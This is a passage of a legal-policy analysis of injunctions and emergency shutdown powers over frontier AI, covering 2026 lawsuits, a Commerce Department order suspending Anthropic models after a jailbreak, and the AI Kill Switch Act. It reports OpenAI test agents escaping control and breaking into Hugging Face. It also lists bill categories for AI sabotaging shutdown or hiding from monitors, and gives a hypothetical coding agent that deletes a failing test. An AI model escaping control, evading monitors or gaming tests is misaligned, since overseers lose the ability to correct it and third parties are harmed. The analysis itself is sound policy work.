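Anthropic's argument is stronger against fines than against injunctions. A fine punishes a company for misjudging a standard that experts still dispute, whereas an injunction requires it to change its future conduct. The August compromise roughly followed this distinction. It still allowed injunctions before harm occurred but limited the main penalty to cases of harm or imminent risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was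 not certain.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also wrote that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, so it would apply strict standards even to a large model's basic functions. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. His objections were about which models the law should cover and did not address whether a judge should be able to stop one. In 2026 he proposed his own emergency shutdown plan.

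Wiener's next bill, SB 53, avoided the dispute, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, and it gives courts no special power to order a shutdown.

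### The lawsuits of 2026

Plaintiffs who want a court to stop a developer have therefore turned to older, more general laws. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, Uthmeier asked that court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). He also wants the court to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT.

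Uthmeier argues in his motion that OpenAI's leaders have themselves called for limits and asked the government to "tie them to the mast". His argument has some merit, because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to its competitors, and companies that agree to slow down together risk an antitrust case. One lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of making such an agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). A court order would protect OpenAI from that charge. But an order against OpenAI alone would not slow its competitors, and its leaders' public support for regulation does not mean they consent to this injunction.

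Four nonprofits asked for much more on 12 November, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco Superior Court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful. Three involve deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The other two are developing AI that improves itself and developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks.

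*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), by Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, draws much of its evidence from the companies' own warnings. It quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites a stock-market filing of 10 November, in which Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That warning supports what Wiener's side argued in 2024, because liability deters a company less when neither it nor its insurers could pay.

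California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November. His narrower case concerns how OpenAI tests its models. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards during testing, missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about how closely it watched them. It also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests.

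Bonta relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, the law against conduct that harms a whole community. He wants the court to order OpenAI to stop its risky activities, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI* (Barmann, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. His reply does not address the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own monitoring, though it may be a reason to sue the other laboratories too.

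SB 1047 might not have made Bonta's case much easier. It banned using a dangerous model but exempted training and "reasonable evaluation", and the agents escaped during testing. Bonta would have had to argue that the tests were unreasonable, or that OpenAI had neglected its duties before training. He would also have had to connect the break-ins to a risk of critical harm, and the bill set the threshold for that far above the damage a typical hack causes.

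### What a plaintiff has to show

To win a permanent injunction in California, a plaintiff has to prove the violation and show that it is likely to continue or happen again. A company can sometimes defeat the request by changing its practices before the judge rules, although the judge may doubt a change made only after someone sued. For a preliminary injunction, which applies until trial, the judge considers how likely the plaintiff is to win and which side would suffer more in the meantime.

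Bonta has an advantage because California courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant when a public authority enforces a law that provides for injunctions and shows that it will probably win. The defendant can rebut this by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, and the judge then weighs the two harms. In 2020 the state sought such an injunction against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft. A judge ordered them to stop classifying their drivers as contractors, and an appeals court upheld the order even though it would have changed their whole business.

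That presumption does not apply to the nonprofits. They must also show that they lost money or property because of the practices they challenge. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can do this by showing that it had to divert staff and funds to respond to a threat to its mission, but spending on the lawsuit itself does not count.

To win on the nuisance claim, Bonta must show that OpenAI's conduct interferes substantially and unreasonably with the public's rights. Courts can stop a nuisance before it does damage, but a mere fear of harm is not enough. Bonta can rely on the break-ins, which have already happened, while the nonprofits' largest claims, such as the danger of human extinction, depend on forecasts.

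The order also has to fit the violation. If Bonta proves that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a poorly sealed environment, a judge could require it to seal and monitor that environment, or to stop the tests until it has. A freeze on all advanced AI goes well beyond that. California judges can refuse an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law if it would require them to settle complex economic policy. The five companies will surely ask for such a refusal, and they can point out that Congress is considering an AI bill. The nonprofits' best answer is that Congress has not passed it, but even a sympathetic judge might prefer to restrict particular practices instead.

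Florida's test for a temporary injunction is similar. Uthmeier must show a substantial likelihood of winning, irreparable harm without the order, the lack of an adequate alternative such as money, and a benefit to the public. Florida courts often presume irreparable harm when the state is enforcing a law. Uthmeier's difficulty is connecting the order to the law. A court can readily use a consumer-protection law to stop misleading statements about ChatGPT's safety, but using it to stop OpenAI from training its next model would be a much larger step.

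None of the three requests had led to a reported ruling by mid-November. By then, Uthmeier's motion had been pending for more than six weeks, while the attack on Hugging Face had lasted about two and a half days. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day in an emergency, but only if someone knows about the emergency and asks for one. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it happened.

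## Emergency shutdown orders issued before a court has ruled

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's newest models, about a day after officials heard that one of them might be dangerous. The department did not go to court first, and no court had ruled on the order before the department lifted it on 30 June. Members of Congress, California's governor and two British parliamentarians have proposed other emergency powers.

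### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strict safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the administration that its own researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

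Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter, from commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

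Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone, Americans included, although Lutnick had not ordered a shutdown. Its older models stayed available. As with ChatGPT in Italy in 2023, a narrower restriction led to a full block, but this one was worldwide.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick lifted the remaining controls four days later, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. By then it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon had found. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique over 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.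 The company promised the government early access to future models, staff to help test them, and computing power for joint research.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Officials gave different reasons for the order. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, according to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. In his letter, Lutnick gave neither reason. He relied on a rule about technology that might reach foreign military-intelligence users and did not mention cybersecurity, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' legal basis for ban on Anthropic's most powerful models*.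 These reasons imply different conditions for lifting the order, since a better classifier can fix a jailbreak but cannot strengthen the government's own systems.

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with the report. She thought the researchers had asked the model the kind of question that people defending a system ask every day.

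The government's best argument is that nobody could have known this on 12 June. A jailbreak that unlocks something trivial might be a step towards one that unlocks the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. That could justify pausing for a few days to run tests. It is a weaker reason for restricting Fable 5 for 18 days, particularly if the tests could be as simple as giving the same prompts to other models.

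### Retaliation, fair notice and export law

The order followed a long dispute between Anthropic and the administration. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. A court blocked those sanctions with a preliminary injunction. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, calls the sanctions unconstitutional retaliation and the June order a continuation of it. It says other models with similar hacking abilities faced only voluntary testing. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and an official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level.

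In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) objects to the procedure regardless of the motive. Frazier argues that under the rule of law, people can find out which rules apply to them before they act, officials stay within clear legal authority, and the government treats similar cases alike. In this case, the public learned of the order from Anthropic, and hardly anyone had expected export law to apply to a chatbot. The complaint about lack of notice holds even if the danger was real, but the complaint about unequal treatment depends on whether Fable 5 was similar to its competitors.

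The order's legality is also in doubt. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence and takes effect without public rulemaking. The department has often sent such letters to stop chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face, though he doubts that using a model remotely is an export.

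Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines that doubt in detail. Under export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to their home country. But someone who sends Fable 5 a prompt receives only an answer, not the weights. The Commerce Department could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers. However, the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a compiled program as such an export, even though a skilled programmer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct the source code from it.

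In a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick on 18 June for the order's legal basis, the technical evidence and the criteria for lifting it. On 23 June an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the case once access returned. The court therefore never decided whether the order was lawful, and officials may never have to defend other emergency orders that they lift within weeks.

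### The AI Kill Switch Act

One of the four signatories, the California Democrat Ted Lieu, introduced a bill with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran on 23 July to create a dedicated shutdown power. The draft Lieu released, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers AI systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices. It applies to a company that offers such a system to others through a hosted service or similar means and that, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

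These companies would have to be able to stop a system running, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about it. The department's secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determining that a covered incident had occurred. There are four kinds:

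- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It enters a "loss-of-control scenario", which means pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

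None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses.

The loss-of-control category is very broad because it requires no minimum harm. The bill's examples are serious, such as a system that gains access to its own weights without permission, but they are only examples. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program might also be pursuing an unintended goal. The main protection against overreaction is that the secretary's order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which for the coding agent might mean suspending one account.

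A company under an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or a similar review. Preserving the weights keeps the evidence and, unlike the deletion the FTC ordered, lets the company restart the model if the order turns out to be a mistake.

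The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to review the order. Federal appeals courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they consider a case, and the draft does not remove that power. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. That is about 15 times the average daily revenue of a company that barely meets the $500 million threshold.

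The bill would probably not have authorised the June order. A jailbreak involves a person misusing a model, which fits none of the four categories well, and Amazon's researchers had found this one by testing. Fable 5 was also three days old and had earned nothing in 2025. Unless "technology" means the whole Claude family, the bill would not cover a new model until the year after it first earned $500 million. The secretary could change this in the annual updates the bill requires to the definitions of covered companies and systems.

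### Would the bill have reached the Hugging Face breach?

*AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that Lieu presented the bill as a response to AI that has "gone rogue". Two days before he introduced it, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face. But the draft does not match the breach well, and it is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure.

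Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began in an internal test that prompted the models to attempt advanced hacking, and that it involved a model OpenAI had not released. An unreleased model has no customers and no revenue, so on a narrow reading OpenAI would not be a covered company for that model. On a broader reading, OpenAI is covered because of ChatGPT and must be able to shut down all its large systems, released or not. The emergency clause gives the broader reading some support because it refers to the company without repeating that customers must have access to the system.

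The government would then have to show that the testing exemption does not apply. It could argue that red-teaming has to take place in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agent reached another company's servers. OpenAI could reply that the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The government has the better argument, because otherwise the most serious escapes would be exempt just because they started in a laboratory, but a judge could still apply the exemption as written.

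If the exemption did not apply, the loss-of-control category probably would, because OpenAI had told its models to hack but had not intended them to hack Hugging Face. The government would not need to prove $100 million of damage.

Even so, the order would have come too late to stop the attack, which was over before OpenAI learned of it. The company would then have had 15 days to report it. An order could still have stopped further runs of the same model and preserved the records for investigators. To interrupt an attack in progress, the department would need to know about it within hours, which depends on how well companies monitor their tests.

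By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. If it doesn't pass, he can reintroduce it from a stronger position, because Democrats will control the House and have elected him chair of their caucus.

### The proposals in California and the United Kingdom

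Governor Gavin Newsom's plan, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. It grew out of his September order, which revived parts of SB 1047, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Under the plan, the state would set minimum safety standards for AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026).

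This plan addresses what went wrong at OpenAI more directly than Lieu's bill, which applies only after an incident. Independent testers could check whether a test environment was sealed before anyone ran a hacking model inside it. But the plan's condition for a shutdown is looser, because "emergency" could cover almost anything until lawmakers define it. They would also have to decide which official gives the order and how quickly a court reviews it.

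The plan consists of recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January, so its future depends on the Legislature and his successor. Congress could also obstruct it by passing the FRONTIER Act, a rival federal bill that would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a revision on 19 November that would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one.

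In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones have put forward amendments on emergency powers over AI. British ministers' orders are normally open to judicial review, and a judge can suspend an order while the case continues. A company could therefore challenge an order in court even if the amendments did not create a special appeal.

### Can the order come before the court?

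Safety groups want governments to be able to act before a disaster. ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, warns that people might be unable to regain control of a sufficiently capable AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI development. The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, drafted a model bill in 2024 under which a new federal agency would license the most advanced systems and have emergency powers to stop them. By these groups' reasoning, a shutdown under Lieu's bill may come too late, since the bill requires an incident to have occurred.

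Anthropic accepted part of this case in its statement on the June order, which supported a government power to block unsafe releases as long as it follows a transparent process set out in law. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who should decide, on what evidence, and how soon someone else reviews the decision.

Speed is the usual reason for letting an official decide, and it is a much stronger reason when an attack is still under way. An AI agent can copy itself or attack a network in minutes, and a judge needs time to read the evidence. Neither of the summer's emergencies shows that a court was too slow. At Hugging Face, the delay occurred because OpenAI didn't know what its agent was doing. In June, officials had most of a day, which is long enough to get a temporary restraining order, and a court can sometimes grant one without hearing the other side. But there was no law that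 Anthropic was clearly breaking. Congress could pass such a law and still leave the decision to a judge.

Officials can also be wrong. If Anthropic's test results are correct, the order removed a tool from the public while leaving the same ability available in other models. Lieu's bill would reduce that risk by requiring a defined incident and a proportionate response, but it doesn't require a technical assessment from outside the government. It also sets no expiry date for orders, so a mistaken one would last until the secretary or a court ended it.

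US constitutional law does not always require a hearing before the government acts. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors immediately close surface mines that endangered the public, partly because mine owners could get a prompt hearing afterwards. That law gave officials five days to respond to a request for temporary relief. Lieu's bill sets the same five-day limit for reconsideration but treats silence as a refusal, so a company's request could be denied without explanation. Requiring written reasons would be a small burden on the government and would give the D.C. Circuit a rationale to review.

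The June order makes political abuse the hardest objection to dismiss. An administration that was already fighting Anthropic used a broadly worded power against Anthropic alone. Consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence would offer little protection, because the president appoints both and can dismiss them. The required report to Congress would help more because it must state the determination behind the order, but the bill sets no deadline for it. The court is the best safeguard, and a judge blocked the Pentagon's sanctions on Anthropic, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did in June.

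EFF also objects on free-speech grounds. In the 1990s it fought export controls on encryption software and helped establish that the US Constitution protects computer code as speech. If courts extend that protection to AI models, a shutdown order might count as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before a court has found it unlawful. The Supreme Court held in 1965 that a film censor must go to court promptly and prove its case there. Lieu's bill instead leaves the company to sue and sets no deadline for a ruling. The government would answer that it is stopping a model's actions, such as breaking into computers, rather than speech. That argument works for an agent that has escaped its operator's control, but less well for a chatbot that explains a software flaw.

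Much of the harm from a shutdown falls on customers. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it went offline, Nolan reports. Many could switch to an older Claude model, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that they might first have to check the replacement against their contracts and industry rules. Lieu's bill requires the department to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its general rules, but does not repeat that requirement for emergency orders, when a hospital would need it most. The bill gives only the company under the order an express right to challenge it in the D.C. Circuit.
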